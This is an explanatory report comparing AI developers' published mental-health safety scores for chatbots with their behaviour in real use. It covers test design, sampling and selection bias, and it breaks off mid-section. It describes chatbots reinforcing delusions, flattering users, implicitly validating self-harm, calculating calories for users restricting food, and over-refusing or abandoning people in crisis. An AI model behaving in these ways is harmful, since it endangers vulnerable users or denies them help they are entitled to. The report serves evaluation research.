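# Mental-health safety of AI chatbots: how published system-card results compare with behaviour in deployment

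## Background on system cards and people in crisis who use chatbots

Companies that develop AI chatbots test how their models respond to people who are suicidal, psychotic, manic or emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They publish some of the results in system cards, which are documents released with a model to report its safety tests. Some developers call them model cards. Each developer writes the card for its own model and largely decides which tests to include.

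Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, though they may add to it later. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a system card in August 2025 and replaced ChatGPT's default version of the model on 3 October. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) gives safety results for the new version and compares it with the version of 15 August. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, after the public had been using the new version for 24 days.

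### The model and the product

Most system cards describe a model, the trained software that takes in text and produces a reply, but people use a product in which the model is only one part. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* describes chatbots as the "user-facing access point" to language models. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, separates three layers at which a company can act: the data that trains the model, the way the product offers a suicide helpline, and the policy on when to escalate a conversation.

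Suppose a student tells ChatGPT that she cannot see the point of going on. She is using a consumer app, which is a developer's own chat product on the web or a phone. Claude and Gemini are other examples. The app puts a system prompt before her message, which gives the model standing instructions that she normally does not see. The developer may also have added system-level safeguards, including classifiers (programs that sort messages by risk), a banner with a crisis line's number, software that estimates her age, and parental controls that can alert a parent. The system prompt and safeguards affect what she sees on the screen, as does the model itself.

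A researcher who wants to know how the model handles the same sentence will probably write a short program to send it through the application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages to a model directly, rather than type it into a phone. Companies that build their own apps on another firm's model also use the API. The student's sentence then reaches the model with the researcher's system prompt or with none, no banner appears, and no parent is notified. The reply may differ even if the model is the same.

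ChatGPT may switch models partway through a conversation. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, whichever model the user had picked. A safety brochure from OpenAI (2025), dated October, describes this router in use but with a revised rule, under which conversations showing such signs would go to GPT-5 Instant if they had begun with a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. A user in distress could therefore get an answer from a different model than the one they chose, and would then need to consult a different system card. In May 2026 OpenAI described an additional safeguard, "safety summaries", which carry earlier warning signs forward so that the model can take them into account later.

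Experts warn that some guardrails may not work and that their development may lag behind the technology, according to the November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO also lists system prompts among the settings that companies have to adjust to make a chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy matters much more when a user believes that strangers are controlling her thoughts than when she is asking about recipes.

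### How mental health entered system cards

OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm before 2025. That year, the public learned more about what people had been telling chatbots. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had been using ChatGPT as a therapist named Harry.

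Her parents chose not to sue, but other bereaved families did, alleging that chatbots had led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. By February 2026, when OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work*, a court had coordinated some of the ChatGPT cases into a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect more cases.

OpenAI acknowledged in the original GPT-5 card that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. It followed up with the October addendum. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), published the same day, gives a longer explanation and describes how more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses and advised on the approach. In it, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its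 standard tests for future models, alongside suicide and self-harm. OpenAI mentioned no lawsuits in either announcement, so the order of events suggests a connection to them but doesn't prove one.

That left three areas, and they are quite different things to test.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a range of states in suicide and self-harm, from self-injury that relieves emotional pain, with no wish to die, through a passive wish to be dead and active suicidal thoughts, planning and intent, to preparation and an attempt. People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within one conversation. Test writers have to decide which of these states the chatbot should recognise, and whether it should recognise them from hints as well as plain statements.

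Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs held despite the evidence. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and mood, usually with poor judgement. OpenAI puts both in one category, which also includes milder signs such as an isolated delusion. The relevant failure is delusion reinforcement, which means treating the belief as true or elaborating on it. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing and inserting thoughts. OpenAI wants the chatbot to take the fear seriously and state plainly that no aircraft can do this. OpenAI did not give depression its own category because it considered that its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form.

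Emotional reliance is an attachment to a chatbot that harms a person's relationships or well-being, or interferes with their obligations. It can occur without an emergency. A user can also be fond of a chatbot without being harmed, and OpenAI tries to distinguish such healthy use from exclusive attachment. A single message often isn't enough to tell them apart.

### How many people are affected

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement also estimated how often each kind of sign appears among ChatGPT's users in a given week. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reports the user count given that month by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the estimates by that count to get the figures in the fourth column below.

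| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users | People a week, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column uses a more recent user count of 1.2 billion. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* attributes this figure to OpenAI in late September 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, repeats it for December. The column is an extrapolation because it assumes that the October 2025 percentages still hold a year later, with 50% more users. OpenAI warned that these percentages might change materially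 as its methods and users changed. NPR did the same calculation in August 2026 with 900 million users and estimated that more than 1.35 million people a week expressed suicidal plans or intent.

The rows cannot be added to get a total, because one person may show signs of more than one kind. At 800 million users, the total is between 1.2 million people, if the largest group includes everyone in the other two, and 2.96 million, if no one belongs to more than one group.

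The columns also measure slightly different things. For suicide, the share of users includes only people whose conversations contain explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. All of these figures count possible signs, not diagnoses, and the detection system allows some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases.

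Surveys give much larger numbers because they count anyone who has used a chatbot for mental-health advice. GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 did so in 2025. The National Academy of Medicine reports that 13 per cent of people under 18 and 22 per cent of those over 18 have done so. These figures include people who ask how to sleep better before an exam, and most of the people counted are probably not in crisis. GAO notes that, as of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental-health care.

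### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A claim that a chatbot is "safe" or "unsafe" for people in crisis may refer to any of four things:

- The score on a test set: the share of prepared conversations in which the model's reply meets a written standard. This is the usual figure in a system card.
- The behaviour of the product under test: what happens when a tester opens the app and writes as a person in distress might.
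- The failure rate in real conversations: how often the chatbot responds badly to actual users who show signs of crisis.
- Harm to people: deaths, injuries and worsened illness that would not have happened without the chatbot.

OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's standards in 91 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company had picked those conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warned that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Applying the remaining 9 per cent to 1.2 million people therefore does not show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal users every week. A reader could equally underestimate failures by relying on a near-perfect score on short exchanges, which does not measure how the app behaves after several hundred messages.

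Figures from real traffic also have to be interpreted with care. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and the new model had together cut non-compliant responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent, but it did not publish the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. Because so many people use ChatGPT, those two cases would differ by a very large number of responses.

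Tests of single replies are even further from measuring harm. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US suicide and crisis line, to Sophie Rottenberg, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. A grader who checked only whether the chatbot had recommended human help would have passed those replies. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from confiding in other people. No test of single replies could settle that, because it depends on months of use and on what her daughter would otherwise have done. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person with intent to die needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and that chatbots do not provide one.

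Researchers also could not easily infer the quality of replies from deaths. Suicide is hard to predict even for clinicians who know the patient. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of a hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. They also point out that a chatbot that ends a conversation as a precaution may do harm by abandoning someone in a crisis. Long-term studies of users could help. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, found that much of the existing knowledge comes from short-term studies or companies' own disclosures, and suggested that Congress consider funding longer studies. Because there is so little evidence on harm, this report makes the narrower comparison that is possible now. It examines how well a product's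 score on a test set predicts its behaviour under test, and how often the product fails its actual users.

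## How developers produce their published mental-health scores

In its October 2025 addendum, OpenAI scored the updated GPT-5 at 0.926 for mental health, a category that covers psychosis, mania and isolated delusions. The August version had scored 0.273. To interpret that change, readers need to know which conversations OpenAI used, how it set up the model, which replies it graded and what it counted as a pass. Anthropic, which develops Claude, makes most of these choices differently, so its percentages can't be compared directly with OpenAI's scores.

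### One score from start to finish

OpenAI begins by assembling conversations. In the announcement that accompanied the addendum, it reported using more than 1,000 for the mental-health test. As in its self-harm test, OpenAI chose difficult cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, published on 12 November 2025, describes such conversations as typically very long, with bad replies from past models in the earlier turns. For instance, a model may take over after a user has described a plot against her at length and an older model has agreed that the plot exists.

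The model under test writes the next reply, and OpenAI grades only that reply. An automated judge, which is another language model, compares it with OpenAI's content policy and decides whether the policy forbids it. OpenAI then calculates the metric it calls not_unsafe:

not_unsafe = replies that do not break the policy ÷ all replies graded

If the test had exactly 1,000 conversations, a score of 0.926 would mean 926 passes and 74 failures. OpenAI publishes the mental-health score in a table with its scores for hate, extremism and other prohibited content. It calls the full set of tests Production Benchmarks because the conversations represent difficult examples from real traffic ("production" is the industry's word for live use). OpenAI introduced these tests after its models scored nearly full marks on an earlier set, which could then no longer measure progress.

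The metric only measures whether a reply breaks the policy, so a vague or unhelpful reply can pass. The announcement describes what is almost certainly the same result more generously, as "92% compliant with our desired behaviors", and press coverage such as Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* repeated that wording. Someone who read only the announcement might conclude that 92 per cent of the replies were good, but the addendum supports only the weaker conclusion that about 93 per cent did not break the policy.

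OpenAI's announcement and its addendum give different figures for suicide and self-harm. Windows Central reports the announcement's figures as a rise from 77 to 91 per cent. The addendum scores self-harm intent and self-harm instructions separately, with intent rising from 0.874 to 0.933 and instructions from 0.805 to 0.890. Both of the older scores are above 77 per cent, so no average of them could produce the announcement's figure, which presumably comes from different conversations or a different standard.

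OpenAI reports that clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model, in a sample of 677 from difficult mental-health conversations. In the automated test, the failure rate fell by about 90 per cent, from 72.7 to 7.4 per cent. These results don't contradict each other, because they use different older models as the baseline and different standards of failure. But the gap suggests that the automated result may overstate the improvement a clinician would see.

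### Scores for the same model in two cards

The addendum marks the August model's scores for mental health and emotional reliance with asterisks. OpenAI explains that these tests did not exist when that model launched and that it ran them retrospectively, so it could not have considered the score of 0.273 before the release. OpenAI does not name the models whose failures it collected for the tests. If the August model was among them, its low score partly reflects the choice of cases.

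OpenAI tested the same two versions again for the GPT-5.1 addendum, which it published 16 days later. The table compares the results.

| Category | August model, October card | August model, November card | October model, October card | October model, November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273* | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507* | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
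| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.943 |

The large gain in mental health appears in both cards, so it is probably not an accident of one test run. The gain in emotional reliance shrinks from 47 points to 30 because the August model scored much higher the second time. The gain in self-harm intent disappears, with both versions scoring 0.893. OpenAI does not explain these differences, although it had warned in October that the new tests might change. In later cards, it warns that policies, graders and test sets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores across cards. The safest comparisons are between models in the same table.

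OpenAI's November card also includes reasoning models. On mental health, GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.466, about half the score of the October version of GPT-5 Instant. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.684 and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883. But on self-harm, GPT-5 Thinking did better than the October Instant model, scoring 0.959 for intent and 0.979 for instructions.

These scores may help to explain why OpenAI, which had first planned to route conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, was routing many of them to GPT-5 Instant by October 2025. GPT-5 Instant scored better with users who have delusions, although the reasoning model scored slightly better with users asking about self-harm.

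### Safeguards and reasoning settings

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, both of which ChatGPT began using on 6 August 2026. It repeats the October 2025 warning that the cases are hard and the error rates unrepresentative, and adds two conditions.

OpenAI tests the model without system-level safeguards, such as crisis banners or alerts to parents, so that the score reflects only the model's own behaviour. It runs all safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available in the product, because the vast majority of use happens at that setting. For dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, it uses the highest setting instead, to find the upper limit of what the model can do.

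Testing without safeguards probably gives a lower score than testing the full product would. The effect of the reasoning setting is harder to guess. The November 2025 results suggest that more reasoning could lower a score for delusions and raise one for self-harm, but they come from separate models, not two settings of one model.

### Conversations with a simulated user

The user's messages in a prepared conversation are fixed in advance, so the test cannot show how a user would respond to the model's reply. OpenAI therefore also runs what it calls dynamic tests, in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. OpenAI describes these simulations as realistic but adversarial, and says they help find problems that emerge only over long exchanges.

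In a dynamic test, the model under test writes every reply, and OpenAI grades all of them instead of only the last. The score, still called not_unsafe, is the share of the model's messages that comply with the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 for mental health, 0.961 for emotional reliance and 0.901 for self-harm. Its predecessor, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 0.991, 0.989 and 0.967, and OpenAI acknowledges that the drop in the self-harm score is statistically significant. The Production Benchmarks, which grade only the final reply, show almost no difference between the two models on self-harm, with scores of 0.934 and 0.937.

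The August card also introduced separate tests for users under 18, for whom OpenAI applies stricter rules on eating disorders and emotional reliance, among other topics. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 for self-harm, 0.921 for emotional reliance and 0.808 for eating disorders, the lowest of its six scores. The June update of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 0.635 for eating disorders. OpenAI nevertheless reports no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models. If that applies to eating disorders, the test set must be small, because a rise from 63.5 to 80.8 per cent would be significant in a standard comparison of two independent samples with about 50 conversations per model.

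OpenAI changed its reporting again in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. The main metric became the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. This matters for models that can operate other software. OpenAI also plotted how often the model refuses legitimate requests. Without such a check, a model could score well on not_unsafe by turning away anyone who mentioned suicide, including a student writing an essay on prevention, as long as the policy did not count the refusal as a violation.

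For self-harm, the Astra card adds conversations in which the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the whole exchange. OpenAI ran these both with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. It reports significant gains on all of these tests. OpenAI also ran the tests for under-18s with teen protections in place. It therefore no longer always tests the model without added safeguards, so readers have to check the conditions for each score.

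### Anthropic's three kinds of test

In a post from late 2025, Anthropic described three ways of testing how Claude responds to suicide and self-harm. It ran all three without the system prompt that Claude normally receives in the company's app.

In a single-turn test, Claude receives one message with no earlier conversation. Anthropic writes the test messages. Some show clear risk, while others are harmless, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, or ambiguous, such as fiction or an indirect expression of distress. Anthropic reports how often Claude responds appropriately to messages that show clear risk and how often it refuses to help with harmless ones.

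In a multi-turn test, the user may reveal more as the conversation continues. Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers sources of help without being overbearing, and avoids refusing too readily or disclosing too much.

The stress test uses real conversations about mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users shared anonymously through a feedback button. Anthropic gives a newer model the first part of a conversation and asks it to continue. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies and sometimes handled the situation badly, but the newer model reads those replies as its own. Changing course is difficult because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have already said. The test measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, and Anthropic notes that it does not measure how likely Claude is to respond well from the beginning.

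Single messages with clear risk had become too easy to separate the models, but the other two tests showed large differences. Opus 4.1, the older model, responded appropriately to single messages 97.2 per cent of the time, compared with 98.6 per cent for its successor, Opus 4.5, and 98.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, another model in the newer family. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 4.1 scored 56 per cent, Opus 4.5 scored 86 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 78 per cent. In the stress test, they scored 36, 91 and 73 per cent respectively.

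Anthropic measured delusion reinforcement with an "automated behavioral audit", in which one Claude model acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges, another judges the transcript, and people check some of the judgements. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of user delusion, where lower is better. Anthropic published only these relative scores, so readers can't compare them with OpenAI's 0.926 or work out how often any of the models encouraged a delusion.

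Anthropic also ran a stress test for sycophancy, using a broad set of older conversations that it had not filtered for bad replies. The newer models did poorly, with Opus 4.5 correcting course appropriately in 10 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and its testing showed that users could find this excessive. The scores may also be low because some of the unfiltered conversations contained little to correct.

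### Anthropic's 2026 scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the methods more fully. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. The scores below are for version 5.1 and earlier models. Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

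For each multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts specify who a simulated user is, what they want and what tactics they use to get it. Claude Opus 4.6 then plays that user. Anthropic assesses the conversation against a rubric for the relevant risk area and counts it as a success only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The single-turn prompts cover seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean.

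Anthropic reports results for the API without a system prompt and for its own app. It tests both without the additional safeguards it uses in the live product. The table gives the API results, in per cent, with Anthropic's margins of error.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm, single message | Suicide and self-harm, whole conversation | Disordered eating, single message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30 ± 0.34 | 60 ± 14 | 95.69 ± 0.96 |
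| Opus 5 | 99.28 ± 0.20 | 69 ± 9 | 96.89 ± 0.56 |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80 ± 0.30 | 63 ± 10 | 97.07 ± 0.53 |
| Fable 5 | 99.34 ± 0.30 | 58 ± 14 | 97.88 ± 0.67 |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67 ± 0.22 | 54 ± 14 | 97.88 ± 0.66 |

With the app's system prompt, Fable 5.1's score for whole conversations rises from 60 to 94 per cent.

Anthropic does not state how many conversations it used, but readers can estimate the number from the margins. If a margin is a conventional 95 per cent interval, it equals about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of conversations. For Fable 5.1, p is 0.60 and the margin is 0.14, so n is about 47. The same calculation gives about 100 for Opus 5 and 90 for Sonnet 5. These numbers are roughly twice as large, which fits Anthropic's practice of pooling results with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both settings. The test therefore probably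 uses about 50 conversations per setting. The estimate is uncertain because conversations that share a specification may resemble one another, and Anthropic may have allowed for that in its margins.

A test of that size can reveal only large differences. Fable 5.1 scored 6 points more than Mythos 5, but the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points, so Anthropic calls the two models comparable. It also calls them comparable on disordered eating, which is harder to justify. Fable 5.1 failed on 4.3 per cent of the risky messages and Mythos 5 on 2.1 per cent, and if the margins are 95 per cent intervals, chance would not normally produce a difference that large. Anthropic also names disordered eating as one reason why Fable 5.1 scored below Opus 5 on its wider set of harmful requests.

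Both the tests and the models have changed since late 2025, so a lower score now does not necessarily mean that Claude has got worse. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of multi-turn conversations, compared with 69 per cent for Opus 5. However, Opus 4.6, which now plays the user, is newer than any of the models in the 2025 post, and Anthropic says that it routinely updates its evaluations.

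Some evidence also points to a real decline. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how the model responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, which updates to the app's system prompt had largely dealt with. Running Opus 4.5 on the current test would help separate the two explanations, but the September card compares Fable 5.1 only with models newer than Opus 4.5.

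Policy experts also read the transcripts, and their observations are more informative than the scores about what goes wrong. Compared with Mythos 5, the new model was more likely to ask directly about suicidal thoughts and to distinguish them from an urge to self-harm without wanting to die. It was less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, a practice Anthropic describes as clinically contested. But it tended to implicitly validate self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief, and it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help. These statements always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support, so a grader checking only for those two things would have missed them.

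Expert review is the card's only multi-turn evidence on disordered eating. Anthropic reports that when users described restricting their food, the model still tended to calculate figures such as calorie estimates, usually to try to persuade them to eat more. It was also more willing than Mythos 5 to comment on a user's health after seeing a photograph of their body. The card does not quantify either tendency, so a later card could not easily show how much either had changed.

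### Comparing the two companies' tests

| Test | Mental-health areas | Turns | Safeguards | Grading | Sample size | Example transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Production Benchmarks | Self-harm; in 2025 also psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance | Long prepared conversation, one new reply | Off | Automated judge applies content policy to the last reply | Over 1,000 for mental health in 2025 | A few example exchanges in the 2025 announcement |
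| OpenAI, dynamic tests | Psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, self-harm | Many, with a simulated user | Off | Content policy, applied to every reply | Not stated | None in the August 2026 card |
| Anthropic, single-turn | Suicide and self-harm, disordered eating | One | Off; with and without the app's system prompt | Whether the reply avoids harm, and whether it refuses harmless requests | Margins of error only | None in the mental-health section |
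| Anthropic, multi-turn | Suicide and self-harm; disordered eating by expert review only | Many, with a simulated user | Off; with and without the app's system prompt | Rubric applied to the whole conversation; experts also read transcripts | Margins of error only | None; described in words |

The two tests with simulated users look the most alike, but their scores have different units. OpenAI's 90.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm is a share of replies, while Anthropic's 60 per cent for Fable 5.1 is a share of whole conversations, and a single bad reply fails the conversation.

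Suppose each of OpenAI's conversations contained ten replies, an illustrative number. If all the bad replies came from conversations in which every reply was bad, about 90 per cent of conversations would contain no violation. If no conversation had more than one bad reply, only 1 per cent would be free of violations. If each reply failed independently of the others, the figure would be 0.901 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. With five independent replies per conversation, it would be 59 per cent, almost the same as Anthropic's score.

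The published figures therefore would not show which of the two models handles these conversations better even if the simulated users and standards were the same. OpenAI could remove one obstacle by also publishing the share of conversations without any violation. It already grades every reply, so this would require no new tests.

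## How test conversations are chosen and what their failure rates can show

If OpenAI had tested the updated GPT-5 on 1,000 random ChatGPT conversations, the model would probably have scored close to 1 for mental health instead of 0.926, because hardly any of those conversations would have involved psychosis or mania. A score depends heavily on which conversations the developer puts in the test. Developers can draw conversations at random from real traffic, collect cases likely to go wrong, or pick individual transcripts to print, and each choice supports different conclusions.

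### Example transcripts

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement includes two exchanges as examples of improved responses. One is the conversation about aircraft that steal thoughts. In the other, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. The replies show how OpenAI wants its model to respond, but they are not evidence of how often it does so.

If a model responds well only one time in ten, a developer who collects 1,000 replies will have about 100 good ones to choose from. The best two may look just like the best two from a model that responds well 99 per cent of the time.

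Bad transcripts in lawsuits and news reports don't show how often chatbots fail either, and a single good transcript proves only that a good reply is possible. But a single bad transcript proves that a serious failure can happen, which matters to anyone deciding whether a safeguard is needed.

### Random samples of real traffic

A developer can directly estimate how often a model fails in use by sampling conversations at random, but the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a developer would need to sample about two million messages to find 1,000 such messages.

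*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of four GPT-5-series models to predict how a newer model would behave. They picked users' messages at random, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the newer model write the next reply. An automated judge then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on its real traffic to test their predictions.

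The results for GPT-5.4 were mixed. The researchers predicted 5.5 self-harm violations per 100,000 replies and found 3.7. For mental health they predicted 3.1 and found 5.2. For emotional reliance they predicted 10.6, a small improvement on the previous model's rate of about 12.6, but found 32.1, about two and a half times that rate.

The newer model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the simulation cannot capture how a user and a model adapt to each other. That could matter especially for emotional attachment, although simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates.

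Even a very large random sample contains few failures of this kind. The researchers checked about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies after release and found self-harm violations at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, or about 26 in total. With so few violations, the margin of error runs from roughly 2.3 to 5.1 per 100,000. The previous model's rate was 5.0, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

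The researchers also excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats, which a person might well choose when discussing something painful. The rates may be higher or lower in the excluded conversations.

Outside researchers have no access to this traffic. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants had agreed to publish. Predictions from 100,000 of its conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough idea of common failures. But if self-harm violations were as rare in WildChat as in GPT-5.4's traffic, 100,000 replies would contain about four of them, too few to compare two models.

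### Deliberately hard cases

Hard cases produce failures much faster than random traffic. GPT-5.4 failed on 1.3 per cent of the self-harm conversations in OpenAI's hard set, so 1,000 of them would yield about 13 failures. Researchers would need around 350,000 replies from random traffic to find as many. A hard set can also include dangerous situations that a random sample would probably miss.

As OpenAI warns, though, failure rates on such cases don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues report both rates for four models, so the two can be compared.

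| Model (reasoning version) | Self-harm violations per 100,000 replies in real traffic | Failure rate on hard cases | Hard-case rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 5.1% | about 910 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.5 | 7.2% | about 1,310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 4.7% | about 940 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 1.3% | about 350 |

Much of the difference arises because the real rate counts every reply, including those about recipes and homework. That can't be the only reason, because the last column shows that dividing every hard-case score by the same number would not give the real rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the hard-case rate rose by about 40 per cent while the real rate hardly changed. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the hard-case rate fell by 72 per cent and the real rate by 26 per cent.

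A more modest use of hard cases is to predict whether a new model will do better or worse than the last. The researchers tested this for nine kinds of prohibited content, including self-harm, across three model updates. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard cases predicted the right direction 7 times and the random sample 12 times. Three of the six misses from the hard cases involved extremism, where no model had failed any test conversation, so the test could not show a change.

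None of the 13 cases involved self-harm, because its real rate never changed that much. Over the three updates, each method got the direction of change for self-harm right twice and wrong once, so there is little evidence that either is better at predicting changes in this area.

### Tests built from an older model's failures

Developers often find hard cases by looking for conversations that an existing model handled badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it distorts comparisons between that model and its successor.

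Suppose an old and a new model are tested on the same 1,000 prompts. Each fails on 100, but both fail on only 10, the overlap expected by chance.

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Old model fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two models are equally safe on these prompts. The developer then builds a test from the 100 prompts that the old model failed. The old model scores 0 per cent because the test contains only its failures, and the new model scores 90 per cent. A chart of these results would show a 90-point improvement where there was none. If the developer had used the new model's failures instead, the scores would be reversed.

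In general, the new model's score on such a test is

score = 1 − (prompts that both models fail ÷ prompts that the old model fails)

The test leaves out the 90 prompts that only the new model fails, which are the ones its developer most needs to find. The score also depends on how many failures the two models share. If they shared 60, the new model would score 40 per cent, even though the two would still be equally safe overall.

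Researchers who build tests of language understanding have known about this problem for years. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, pointed out that if a model makes any errors, someone can build a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will also do badly, whatever their real ability. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions from four existing tests. Filtering lowered scores especially sharply for the model used as the filter, and the ranking of the other models changed with the choice of filter. It also left a larger share of questions on which human annotators disagreed. If the same happens with mental-health tests, comparisons between models could depend on the cases clinicians disagree on most.

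A recent test built from legal exam questions worked well only for the model used to filter it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took multiple-choice questions from a Ukrainian judges' examination and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. On the remaining items, with the question hidden, Haiku got 20.4 per cent right, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 got 51.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 is also the stronger model, so the filtering doesn't explain the whole gap, but it does explain why Haiku scored below chance.

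OpenAI's October 2025 scores for mental health and emotional reliance may reflect a similar effect, if the August version of GPT-5 was among the models whose failures went into the new tests. Selection is possible even though that version scored above zero, because OpenAI may have collected failures from several models and a model's replies vary from one run to the next. For example, if a model fails a conversation half the time and the developer keeps that conversation after seeing one failure, the model has an even chance of passing when retested.

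One way to look for the effect is to compare the tests with OpenAI's estimates from live traffic. On the new tests, failures fell by 90 per cent for mental health and 95 per cent for emotional reliance, compared with estimated falls of 65 and about 80 per cent in live traffic. The self-harm tests were older, so OpenAI had not built them around the August model's failures. Failures on them fell by 47 per cent for intent and 44 per cent for instructions, less than the estimated fall of 65 per cent in live traffic.

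Selection would produce this pattern, in which the new tests exaggerate the improvement and the older ones don't. The pattern doesn't prove that selection was the cause, because the live estimates used a stricter standard than not_unsafe, and the self-harm estimate also included the effect of new safeguards. The live estimates do suggest that the October model improved in all three areas, even if the rise from 0.273 to 0.926 overstates the improvement.

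### What a test with no failures allows

Even if a model passes every conversation in a test, its overall failure rate may be above zero.

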